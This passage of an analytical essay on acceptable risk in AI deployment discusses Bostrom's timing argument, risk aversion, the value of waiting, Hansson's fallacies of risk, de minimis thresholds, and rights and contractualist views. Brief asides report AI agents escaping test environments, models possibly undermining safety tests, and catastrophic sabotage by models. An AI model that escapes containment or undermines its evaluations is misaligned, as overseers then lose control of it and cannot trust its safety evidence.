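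Others reject the idea that the loss of future people makes extinction especially important. Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* is a main source of that idea. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* criticises people who rely on the idea to exempt AI from the standard tools of policy analysis. Bostrom's 2026 paper shows what follows if these critics are right about future people, but it can't show that they are.

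Häggström also objects that Bostrom studies people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, and people might refuse because they don't believe the offer. If they believed it and still refused, the formula above implies that they value a thousand-year life at most about 1% more than an ordinary one. Bostrom could call that a mistake about their own interests, but Häggström regards overriding their preference as paternalism. He also criticises the paper for never mentioning consent.

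Readers on the forum LessWrong have disagreed about whether *Optimal timing for superintelligence* states its conclusions too strongly for its assumptions. One complained that it says flatly that surgery is the appropriate analogy, without adding that this holds only if one cares solely about existing people. The reply was that the title already mentions existing people. The working paper calls it "clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while the forum version calls it "plausible", which is easier to defend when the result depends on assumed numbers.

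Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy, but summaries can easily omit this qualification. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, introduced the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, with the conclusion that "we should go for it", though he noted that a pause near the end might make sense.

### Whether risk aversion is rational

Jones and Bostrom represent caution by assuming that additional wealth or years are worth less to people who already have plenty. After valuing each outcome, they still take an ordinary average. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may also give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In her theory, a gamble with a probability p of the better of two outcomes is worth

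worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where r(p) reflects the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might instead use r(p) = p², and would then value a coin flip between 0 and 100 at 25 instead of 50.

This degree of caution lowers the tolerable risk in Bostrom's simplest calculation from 97% to 83%, with 40 and 1,400 years treated as fixed amounts. It lowers Jones's 4.9% to about 2.5%. For small risks, squaring doubles the weight of the bad outcome, so the developer in the running example would treat its 0.01% risk as 0.02%. That change is modest compared with the 2,000-fold difference between the developer's estimate and the second expert's.

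The main evidence for Buchak's view is a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices can't both maximise expected value, however one values the sums, yet neither seems foolish. Buchak's theory allows both because it lets a small added chance of getting nothing matter more when the alternative is a certain gain.

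Critics reply that people who follow her theory may abandon a sensible plan halfway through, or turn down free information. The second problem is awkward for a theory of AI deployment, since safety testing gathers information. Defenders of ordinary expected value also point out that it gives the best results over many similar choices, because the gains and losses even out. This is a good reason for an insurer to use it, but extinction can happen only once, and no later gains could offset it.

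Buchak has also argued that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume they are as cautious as is reasonable. That applies to a developer, which chooses for millions of strangers. But caution doesn't always favour waiting. Bostrom's heart patient may die with or without the operation, so giving extra weight to the worst outcome does little to favour either option.

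### Waiting and restricted release

When harm is irreversible, even someone who isn't especially risk-averse has a reason to wait. A developer that delays a release can still release the model later, but it cannot undo a catastrophe. Keeping the choice open is valuable if the developer expects to learn something important in the meantime. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) showing that when the harm from a powerful technology is partly irreversible, the best policy can be to adopt it later.

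To see how alternatives change the comparison, suppose that releasing the model in the running example now has expected benefits of $20 billion. Three more months of testing would reduce them to $17 billion but catch half of the cases in which the release would cause a catastrophe. A release restricted to vetted users would bring $12 billion in benefits and a tenth of the risk. The table gives the expected benefits minus the expected harm in billions of dollars, with each death valued at $10 million. (Apart from that value, the figures are invented, and for simplicity the benefits are the same on every estimate.)

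| Probability of catastrophe | Release now | Test for three months | Restricted release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (developer) | **19** | 16.5 | 11.9 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | **12** | 11 | 0 |
| 1% (first expert) | −80 | −33 | **2** | 0 |
| 20% (second expert) | −1,980 | −983 | −188 | **0** |

A different option is best under each estimate. At 0.1%, releasing the model now is much better than never releasing it, but worse than either of the other two options. If the only alternative were never to release, the developer could accept a risk of up to 0.2%. If it can also test for three months first, releasing immediately is best only if the risk is below 0.06%. A developer that compares immediate release only with no release may therefore release the model when testing it first would be better.

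A restricted release also lets the developer observe how real users behave while fewer people can misuse the model. The developer can expand access later if nothing goes wrong, or withdraw the model if something does, provided it has not released the model's files.

The value of waiting depends on what people learn or improve while they wait. When Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests to his model, the expected value of the outcome rises in every scenario he tries, although the tests do not always prolong the wait. In one scenario, they lengthen the average delay from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, good test results justify going ahead sooner, so the delay falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly.

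A pause can also make things worse. Gan separates the danger of moving to more capable systems, which stops during a pause, from the danger of the systems that already exist, which continues. If existing systems carry a risk w each month and research makes no progress, a pause of d months simply adds d × w to the cumulative risk. At 0.2% a month, a year's pause would add 2.4%. If safety knowledge grows at a rate of m a month, the exposure during the pause is equivalent to only

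(1 − e<sup>−md</sup>)/m

months at the initial level. With m at 10%, a year's pause costs about as much as seven months, and the later release is safer as well.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching a superintelligent system against the other threats humanity faces while it waits. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept still greater risks. Better safety techniques might then fail to make the world safer, because they could lead such actors to launch sooner.

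Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. A patient who dies during a year's delay can't benefit from a cure released afterwards. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could push development towards less careful companies or secret military programmes, or let computing power build up until progress resumes in a dangerous rush. These harms are much larger when the delayed system is a superintelligence that would cure most diseases than when it is the next version of a commercial assistant. Delaying an ordinary release by a few months may lose the developer a good deal of revenue but have little effect on anyone else.

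## Why a small risk is not therefore an acceptable one

People who defend a risky technology often skip the work of comparing its release with the alternatives and argue instead that its risk is smaller than one everybody already accepts. In *Fallacies of Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) lists this argument first among ten mistakes that are common in public debates about risk. Curry, in *Fallacies of risk*, a blog post that reprints much of Hansson's article, points out that each fallacy has a converse, so people on either side of a dispute can commit them.

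### The sheer size fallacy

Hansson calls the argument the sheer size fallacy and gives it this form:

1. X is accepted.
2. Y is a smaller risk than X.
3. Therefore, Y should be accepted.

In one of Hansson's examples, someone tells people to accept a chemical because it is less likely to harm them than lightning is. The conclusion can be false even if the premises are true, because people are choosing between the chemical and its possible replacements, not between the chemical and lightning. For example, a farmer has good reason to reject a pesticide if a safer one works as well.

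The argument would be valid if we added the premise that people should accept any risk smaller than one they already accept, but that premise is false. If a driver accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of dying on the road because she needs to get to work, it doesn't follow that a stranger may expose her to a 1 in 40,000 chance of death for his own profit. In the running example, 1 in 40,000 is the risk to each person if the second expert is right that the release has a 20% chance of killing a million people. With the added premise, a developer could justify that release to everyone who drives.

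A smaller risk is at least as acceptable as a larger one if people were right to accept the larger one and the two cases are alike in everything else that matters, such as their benefits, their alternatives, and who bears the risk. This argument can work when a developer compares a model with a predecessor whose risk was acceptable, but not when someone compares AI with driving.

Critics of AI development use this kind of argument too. Häggström would not object to a taxi driver's manoeuvre with a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of killing everyone, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. His conclusion is surely right, but the comparison with crossing a street does little to support it. The manoeuvre is acceptable because the risk is so small that saving even five minutes outweighs it.

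The converse sheer size fallacy is to conclude that risk Y should not be accepted because it is larger than risk X, which is not accepted. Häggström's main comparison comes close to this, since he argues that if a passenger refuses a 1% risk to four people, we should refuse a model that may endanger eight billion. The inference fails if Y brings much greater benefits. A patient who refuses a 1% risk of death for cosmetic surgery may sensibly accept 5% for an operation that cures her cancer. Häggström avoids the fallacy by arguing that the possible harm far exceeds the benefits in both cases, so his argument depends on that claim and not just on the size of the risk.

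### Reading acceptable risk off the record

The argument from sheer size would be stronger if the risks society already tolerates showed what people find acceptable. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science* in 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from accident records. He assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance between risks and benefits by trial and error. For activities such as driving, flying, hunting and skiing, he estimated deaths per hour of exposure and the benefit to each person in dollars.

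Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those others impose on them. He also found that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk from an activity worth twice as much to them.

Starr's method is less crude than the sheer size fallacy because it takes benefits and choice into account. Because it considers choice, it gives AI developers little help. People choose whether to use a chatbot, but the victims of an epidemic that it helped to start would not have chosen that risk. By Starr's results, the developer would have to meet the stricter standard for imposed risks.

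In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues argued that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks. Each option comes with risks, costs and benefits, and people choose from the options they have. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe. Releasing it may be the best option if the alternative is to do without it. If an equally useful version with a 0.001% chance is ready, releasing the first version becomes unacceptable, although its risk hasn't changed. So no single number can be the acceptable level of risk for every decision.

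On this view, accident records show only which options people took, perhaps because they had nothing better or didn't know about the danger. In 1978, Fischhoff and other colleagues asked people about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents thought most should be safer. That is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that existing levels of risk are acceptable.

Fischhoff and his co-authors seem right about individual decisions, but regulators can't examine every option for every product. A general limit, such as the British upper limits on risk that apply whatever the benefits, is still workable if hardly any option above it would be worth taking.

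The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that a society's tolerance of a risk doesn't show that the risk is morally acceptable. The society may have tolerated it only because the people who bore it were poor, badly informed or powerless to object. Two risks with the same probability of death can also differ in how fairly they are distributed and in whether the people exposed to them gain anything.

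Starr's defenders can fairly reply that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than surveys, since people can tell a researcher they want more safety without giving up anything for it. But this doesn't answer Shrader-Frechette's objection, because people who had no real choice revealed very little about their preferences.

### What comparisons are good for

A better defense of risk comparisons is that they expose inconsistency and wasted effort. Suppose a government spends $100 million on a safety rule that saves one life, while road barriers would save a life for every $1 million. Comparing the two shows that spending the same money on barriers would save 100 lives.

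Comparisons can also correct people who overestimate a danger. Econlib's *Risk and Safety* says the risk of getting cancer from chlorinated tap water is even lower than the risk of being killed by lightning. But to decide whether to chlorinate water, people still need to know that chlorine kills dangerous germs and whether another treatment would do so more safely.

An inconsistency also doesn't show which decision to change. If the public tolerates a dangerous industry but objects to a safer AI model, it could accept the model or demand more safety from the industry. There may be a good reason to treat the two differently. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) rejects the idea that every sector should follow one standard for reducing risk, because traffic safety, for example, is connected to town planning, and workplace safety to labour law.

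So even with this reply, only part of the sheer size argument holds. Someone who accepts risk X and rejects a smaller risk Y should explain why. If they can, for example because Y has a safer alternative, the comparison gives them no reason to change their mind.

### Risks too small to matter

Under the *de minimis* principle, decision-makers may ignore a risk below some threshold without comparing it with anything. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The threshold usually applies to the probability of harm, and sometimes to the probability multiplied by the severity.

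In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the legal scholar Matthew Adler writes that American regulators use many such thresholds. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, does not require an inactive waste site to be cleaned up if its pollution adds less than one in a million to a heavily exposed person's lifetime risk of cancer.

Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine is worth it, whereas a *de minimis* risk is left out of the deliberation. Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models "very low, but not fully negligible", so it can't rely on the *de minimis* principle and needs another reason for accepting the risk.

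Like the British limits on individual risk, a threshold of one in a million for each person would permit far too much. The risk from a release with just under a 0.8% chance of killing a million people would count as negligible, despite nearly 8,000 expected deaths.

Lundgren and Stefánsson present this kind of problem as a dilemma. They first argue that no single threshold suits every context. In an imaginary population of 10<sup>20</sup> people, even a 10<sup>−12</sup> chance of death for each person would mean 100 million expected deaths. The threshold must therefore depend on how many people face the risk, so someone has to decide whom to count.

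To take an invented example, suppose a chemical gives each of five million people an independent one in a million chance of death, and that they live in 1,000 towns of equal size. In any one town, the chance that somebody dies is only about 0.5%, so each town might ignore it. Across all the towns, the chance that at least one person dies is

1 − e<sup>−5</sup> ≈ 99.3%.

If each town applies the principle separately, the towns together ignore an almost certain death. A national regulator applying it to everyone would have to consider all the people the chemical will ever reach, as well as other chemicals that companies may introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no one could work this out, so the principle would no longer make decisions easier.

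The first half of the dilemma is stronger than the second. A regulator can often estimate roughly how many people a product will reach, which is enough to show that a town-by-town calculation is misleading.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that ignoring a risk makes a safer option look no better than a more dangerous one. Imagine two playground paints that cost the same and differ only in that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. The safer paint is at least as good whatever happens, and better if a child with the condition visits the playground. In decision theory, it *statewise dominates* the other paint. Yet a buyer who ignores the cancer risk has no reason to prefer the safer paint.

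*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, by the philosopher Martin Smith, suggests that the buyer could use the ignored risk to break ties, and so choose the safer paint. But this only works when the options are otherwise equal. If the dangerous paint were a dollar cheaper, it would be the better choice on everything she had not ignored. Smith's theory would allow her to consider the cancer risk but would not require her to.

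Smith also replaces low probability with *abnormality*. On his view, people may ignore an outcome if it would need a special explanation. This avoids a problem with dividing a risk into parts. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) describes his example of a house with a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing each of two kinds of asbestos. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000, the owner may ignore each kind separately, but not the combined risk of 1 in 10,000. Abnormality doesn't add up like this, because finding one kind or the other is only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two.

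Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that some of the worst outcomes, such as extreme levels of radioactive radon gas in a building, are also the most abnormal. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. High radon would need a special explanation if someone had tested the building materials thoroughly and found nothing, but not if people knew only that levels are low on average.

Smith accepts that his theory sometimes lets people ignore extreme outcomes, and he considers this an advantage. Otherwise, a shopper choosing between two grocery stores might have to consider that one route passes diplomatic buildings, where she could crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Including this possibility in an expected-value calculation could make prices and distances irrelevant.

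The shopper is surely right to ignore the envoy, but the theory has an awkward consequence for AI. If a model passed thorough tests, a later catastrophe would need a special explanation, so the developer might be free to ignore that possibility however many people would die. Smith can reply that the evidence includes more than the tests. After agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, for example, another failure of containment would need much less explanation.

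A more modest defence is that people have limited time, and a safety team can't investigate every disaster that someone can imagine. Adler finds no basis in moral theory for perfectly rational people to use *de minimis* thresholds, but thinks some may be justified as shortcuts. Nobody yet has a good method for telling which ones are. Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, also defend the principle as useful in practice.

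*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives an example of when it stops being reasonable to ignore an unlikely possibility. A man looking for lost ammunition checks a revolver, finds it empty and says that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse, because a mistake could now kill him. Similarly, a developer may leave an unlikely scenario out of an early analysis and still need to examine it before a release.

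### Hansson's other fallacies

Hansson's fallacy of naturalness is the mistake of treating natural things as acceptable and unnatural ones as unacceptable. Radon, for example, is natural but dangerous. This fallacy matters little for AI, and the other seven are more relevant.

| Fallacy | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich's | Nobody can detect a risk from X. | X poses no unacceptable risk. |
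| Technocratic | How dangerous X is is a scientific question. | Scientists should decide whether X is acceptable. |
| Consensus | We must ask the experts about X. | We must ask them for a consensus opinion. |
| Infallibility | Experts and the public disagree about X. | The public is wrong. |
| Pricing | A decision about X has to balance its dangers and its benefits. | The dangers need a value in money. |
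| Delay | We will know more about X if we wait. | Nobody should decide about X now. |
| Proof-seeking | There is no scientific proof that X is dangerous. | Nobody should act against X. |

People who commit the ostrich's fallacy, treating a risk as acceptable because it can't be detected, overlook how much harm can escape detection. Hansson imagines 1,000 people whose exposure to a chemical raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. Five more of them get cancer, but researchers couldn't distinguish this from chance. If the five extra cases were of a very rare cancer, researchers would notice at once. Hansson estimates that even very sensitive studies can miss a risk that kills 1 person in 100, while the most commonly proposed limits on acceptable risk are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

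Anthropic's February 2026 case for Opus 4.6 avoids this fallacy because it doesn't rely only on tests that found no dangerous goals. It also claims that the model was unable to undermine those tests.

Hansson points out that people who are competent to measure a risk are not therefore competent to decide whether others should bear it. Assuming that they are is the technocratic fallacy, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came close to it in a May 2023 interview on NBC's *Meet the Press*. He said that nobody outside the industry could understand what AI makes possible, and that he would rather have the companies set reasonable limits first. Even if he was right about who understands the technology, that would only make the companies the best source of information.

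In a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency cited by Hansson, Wendy Wagner found that officials, industry and environmentalists all disguised policy disputes as scientific ones. They sent scientists to argue about technical details instead of discussing how to act under uncertainty. Something similar could happen with AI if people argue about whether a model's virology score exceeds a threshold and never ask how much risk the public should bear.

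The consensus fallacy is the mistake of thinking that consensus is what makes expert advice useful. Expert committees tend to compromise and rarely publish minority opinions, so their reports can hide how uncertain the experts are. If a committee in the running example settled on 1%, the public might never learn that one member thought the risk was 20%.

Opponents of advanced AI have also asked for consensus. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement doesn't quite commit Hansson's fallacy, because it makes consensus a condition for lifting the ban rather than a way to give advice. But this condition would encourage scientists who want to go ahead to press the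 doubters for a joint statement. The statement avoids the technocratic fallacy by also requiring public support.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, told the BBC in June 2023 that people worry about AI because they can't imagine how anyone could make it safe. He compared this to asking someone in 1930, before jet engines existed, how to make one safe. His example gives a reason for optimism, but his argument comes close to the infallibility fallacy, because explaining why people are worried doesn't show that they are wrong. Hansson adds that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be a large part of the risk. AI experts also disagree so much that the public could not simply adopt their view.

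Jones uses a value of about $10 million for an American life, which is the sort of price Hansson's pricing fallacy concerns. Hansson says he doesn't know whether he would prefer $8,000 or a better mathematics grade for his child. He accepts that nobody can spend unlimited amounts to save a life, but thinks setting a general price makes a moral dilemma look like a calculation.

Putting a price on lives does less harm when the decision would be the same at very different prices. At $10 million per life, the expected harm on the second expert's estimate was $2 trillion. At $1 million per life, it would still be $200 billion, far more than most releases could be worth. But if a modest change in the price would reverse the decision, whoever chose the price has in effect made the decision.

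Cohere leaves self-replicating AI out of its safety framework because research into how likely it is remains immature. This comes close to the delay fallacy, the argument that safety measures should wait until we know more. Hansson considers it one of the most dangerous fallacies because people will always know more later, so they can use the argument at any stage. The problem may also get worse while the company waits, and new research can reveal new uncertainties.

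Some researchers also argue for waiting to train new models until better safety methods exist. Their case is different because postponing a dangerous activity reduces the danger in the meantime. But they too could wait forever unless they specify what they need to learn.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the proof-seeking fallacy when they argue that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to justify government restrictions. They avoid it because they also rely on their premise about what a state may legitimately do. Häggström would put the burden of proof on the developer instead.

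In science, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that a new effect exists. This stops researchers from following every false lead, but it is a poor rule for safety decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes false positives, believing in a danger that doesn't exist, from false negatives, failing to notice a real one. Scientific standards guard mainly against false positives. An airline that suspects a serious engine defect should worry more about false negatives, because delaying a flight unnecessarily is much better than flying with a faulty engine.

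How much evidence a decision requires depends on how bad each possible error would be. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as delaying a safe model, delay is better once the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.1%. A probability just above that would not be scientific proof of danger, but it would be enough to justify waiting.

Demanding that developers prove their models completely safe is also unreasonable, because nobody can prove this about anything. American food regulation takes a middle course. For additives that don't cause cancer, the Food and Drug Administration typically sets the limit for people by dividing the highest dose that didn't harm animals by 100. As Adler explains, this gives reasonable certainty that the additive will do no harm. Dividing by 1,000 would give more certainty, but no finite factor would give complete certainty.

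American law does not always place the burden on the producer. A company needs a licence for a food additive, but the workplace safety agency will not regulate a cancer-causing substance if the added lifetime risk to a worker is substantially below 1 in 1,000. An AI developer that wants lighter rules can cite the workplace threshold, while its critics can cite the licensing of food additives.

Shrader-Frechette argues that when the evidence is uncertain, regulators should put protecting the public ahead of protecting producers from false alarms. Her argument fits AI well because developers profit from a release and have the money, data and access needed to test the model. The main objection is that critics can always think of another disaster, so a developer that had to rule out every one would never release anything.

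A reasonable solution is to divide the burden of proof. Critics should first describe a realistic way the model could cause a catastrophe. The developer should then show that this is very unlikely, with stronger evidence the more people could die. In the running example, the second expert's 20% estimate alone would not shift the burden to the developer, but a plausible account of how attackers could get past the safeguards would. The developer could not answer that account by repeating its 0.01% estimate.

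Hansson points out that regulators can require less proof of a danger without lowering the quality of the science. A cautious regulator should use the same evidence as any other regulator and give each piece the same relative weight, but should need less total evidence before acting. It also has to distinguish serious signs of danger from weak ones, which takes additional scientific work.

Even a developer that meets the burden before a release may have missed something. Before car makers introduced air bags widely around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies representing people of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The bags still caused many injuries, most of them minor, and engineers greatly reduced the number by studying real accidents. AI developers can learn from small failures in the same way, but they can't wait for a catastrophe that kills a million people to find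 out what their tests missed.

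## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

A developer that meets its burden of proof has shown that a risk is small. It must still show that it may expose other people to that risk, which is the premise about permission. To test the main answers on a hard case, suppose the 0.01% in the running example were the chance that the release kills everyone, instead of a million people. The expected number of deaths would be 800,000, and each person's chance of being killed would be 1 in 10,000. British regulators begin to call a yearly risk to a member of the public unacceptable at that level.

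### The problem of paralysis

If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk, almost every act would violate it. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Driving through a town slightly raises each resident's chance of being killed, and heating a house with coal adds to the neighbours' health risks.

If we ignore people's rights and count only totals, a risk is permissible whenever its overall benefits exceed its overall harms. Hansson illustrates what this would allow with a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying, or let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending in the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and letting the gas out leads to 10, so the totals favour sending him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to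 send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

Everyone shares the risk of extinction, so no one is singled out to bear it, but the benefits are unequal. The developer's shareholders may become very rich, while a subsistence farmer who never goes online may gain almost nothing. Hansson thinks it matters morally whether someone who hopes to make a fortune risks his own life or another person's. Adding up the total benefits and harms ignores this difference.

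Moral philosophers were late to study risks imposed on people who have not agreed to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mostly judged acts whose outcomes were certain and left probabilities to decision theory.

### Prohibition and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. A fixed limit would avoid the paralysis of forbidding every risk, but he found no place for one in a traditional theory of rights. If stealing even "a penny or a pin" violates the owner's rights, the theory sets no minimum size for certain harms, and it seems odd to set a minimum probability for merely possible ones. Hansson points out that a small chance of a great harm need not be treated like a small harm, but he agrees that any limit would have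 to come from outside the theory. A rights theorist therefore can't tell from the theory alone whether a 0.01% probability of catastrophe is low enough.

Nozick also considered letting people impose risks if they compensate those they expose. He saw problems with paying only after the harm occurs. People would live in fear of the harm, and those who never suffered it would receive nothing for that fear. A payment that only covers the loss would also leave all the profit with the person who caused it. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

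A developer could in principle pay people in advance for the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, the American value used earlier, a 0.01% chance of death is worth $1,000, and paying eight billion people at that rate would cost $8 trillion. Poorer people would probably settle for less. If the farmer would accept this risk for $10, then $10 would compensate her in full, although she has as much to lose as anyone. She also could not avoid the risk by refusing the money.

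Madeleine Hayenhjelm considers repair instead of payment in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*. One of her principles is that it is wrong to risk a harm greater than people could realistically repair. Extinction is clearly beyond repair. But taken literally, a principle like this would also forbid a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of extinction, so it seems to need a minimum probability too.

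Nozick also asked who should pay when the public forbids a risky act. If the law bars a man with epilepsy from driving, Nozick thought the people who become safer should compensate him, because driving is a normal part of life and losing it puts him at a serious disadvantage. He did not extend this to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on strangers, or to a manufacturer with an unusual and dangerous process. Releasing one of the world's most powerful AI models is more like running the dangerous process than like driving, so on Nozick's view a state could probably forbid the release without compensating the company.

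### Whether a risk alone infringes a right

Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) gives the example of using someone's property to save another person's life, which infringes the owner's right but does not violate it, because the act is permissible. If imposing a risk worked the same way, a careful driver could infringe the rights of everyone in town and still do nothing wrong.

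Thomson doubted that a risk infringes a right if no harm follows. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990) she also considered a narrower right against high risks, but it is hard to say how high a risk would have to be. If only actual harm infringes rights, the release would have a 0.01% chance of infringing everyone's right to life and would otherwise infringe no one's. People could still call the developer reckless, but they could not object beforehand that the release itself infringed their rights, and no one would survive a catastrophe to object afterwards.

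The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that risks are not harms. Suppose 25% of the men exposed to a toxin at work develop a severe lung disease, because only they have the traits that allow the toxin to cause it. Each worker either has those traits or lacks them, so the 25% describes the group, and no worker suffers a one-in-four risk as an additional harm. Claire Finkelstein disagrees and counts exposure to a risk as a harm in itself. Steigleder explains that Perry still thinks risks can infringe rights, because people have a second-order interest in the safety of their basic interests.

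In the extinction case, no hidden trait separates the victims from the survivors. If Perry is right about causes, the release will either kill everyone or kill no one, and the 0.01% reflects the developer's uncertainty about which.

David McCarthy argued in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) that people have a right against risk. To avoid paralysis, in which almost every act is forbidden because it imposes some risk, he allowed that an act may infringe this right and still be permissible, though whoever imposes the risk may then owe compensation. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines this strategy and the alternative of setting a threshold below which a risk infringes no right. He finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold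 lies. Compensation would be difficult to arrange if, for example, every driver in a city owed a tiny sum to every pedestrian.

John Oberdiek agrees with Perry that risks are not harms, but thinks they can reduce a person's autonomy. Suppose someone hides traps in a wood and a walker happens to miss them all. She is unhurt, but the traps left her with fewer safe routes. A risk of human extinction is worse than the traps in one respect, because nobody can avoid it by going elsewhere. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of death leaves nearly all of a person's plans intact, so the loss of autonomy seems slight. Oberdiek defends a right against unjustified risks only, since a right against all risks would forbid almost any action. This leaves open whether the extinction risk from deploying an AI system is justified.

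Steigleder holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of serious harm without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to act in ways that endanger others. He calls a risk an F-risk if generally banning it would restrict people's freedom too much. Ordinary driving is a plausible example. He calls a risk a W-risk if generally permitting it would do too much damage to the well-being of those exposed, and anyone who imposes a W-risk needs a sufficient reason.

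A 0.01% chance of extinction is surely a W-risk. Hardly anyone needs to release a powerful AI model to live a free life, and a general permission would let any company take the same chance with everybody's lives. Besides a low probability, the developer would therefore need a reason strong enough to give to the people it endangers.

### Hansson's system of exchanges

Hansson begins with a right not to be exposed to risk that holds unless something overrides it, and asks what could do so. He reaches his answer, which he first proposed in 2003, by trying a simple rule and correcting it four times:

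1. *A greater benefit to anyone overrides the right.* This lets a company endanger one person for another's gain.
2. *Only a greater benefit to the person exposed overrides it.* This would stop nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from most strangers' driving.
3. *People may also expose one another to the same risk if each gains from the arrangement.* This allows driving but does not let people exchange different risks.
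4. *A social system of risk-taking may expose a person to risk if the system works to her advantage.* She may then have to live near a factory whose products she never uses, while other people live near the one that makes what she buys. But this would permit a society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.
5. *The system must also be equitable.* The person exposed must receive a fair share of its advantages.

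Under the final rule, the developer has to justify the risk to each person, including the farmer, and large total benefits are not enough. It could argue that she already belongs to a system in which strangers' technologies endanger her but also bring her vaccines and better seeds, and that AI is part of it. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary factory but less convincing for the release, because her share of the gains may be tiny and she imposes no comparable risk on the developer. The developer could improve its case by making sure she benefits, for example by supplying cheap medicines that the model helped to discover.

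Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and whether a release passes depends on how broadly one defines the system. Almost any release passes if the system is modern technology as a whole, because most people are better off with it than without it, but hardly any passes if the system is only the model being released. The rule also provides no way to weigh a small chance of losing everything against a steady gain, so two people who accept it could still disagree about the 0.01% risk.

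Even so, the rule is better than counting totals because it requires the developer to find out who gains. A developer that could show only that its users were better off would not have answered the farmer.

### Contractualism before and after the event

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also requires that an act be justifiable to each person. An act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Contractualists decide this by comparing individuals' objections one at a time, without adding them together, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death.

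Contractualists disagree about what counts as a person's objection when the outcome is uncertain. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each person's prospects before the act, while *ex post* contractualists look at the losses people end up with.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends *ex ante* contractualism with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die. Frick thinks the government may choose the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects. An *ex post* contractualist would object that about 1,000 children will die, which is far worse for each of them than a paralysed leg would be for any other child.

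Critics have found faults in both forms. Suikkanen reports in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* the objection that *ex ante* views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. Suppose a sealed list names the 1,000 children whom the second vaccine will fail. On an *ex ante* view, the vaccine is permissible until someone reads the list, although the same children die either way. Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the *ex ante* form has other implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and he recommends the *ex post* form.

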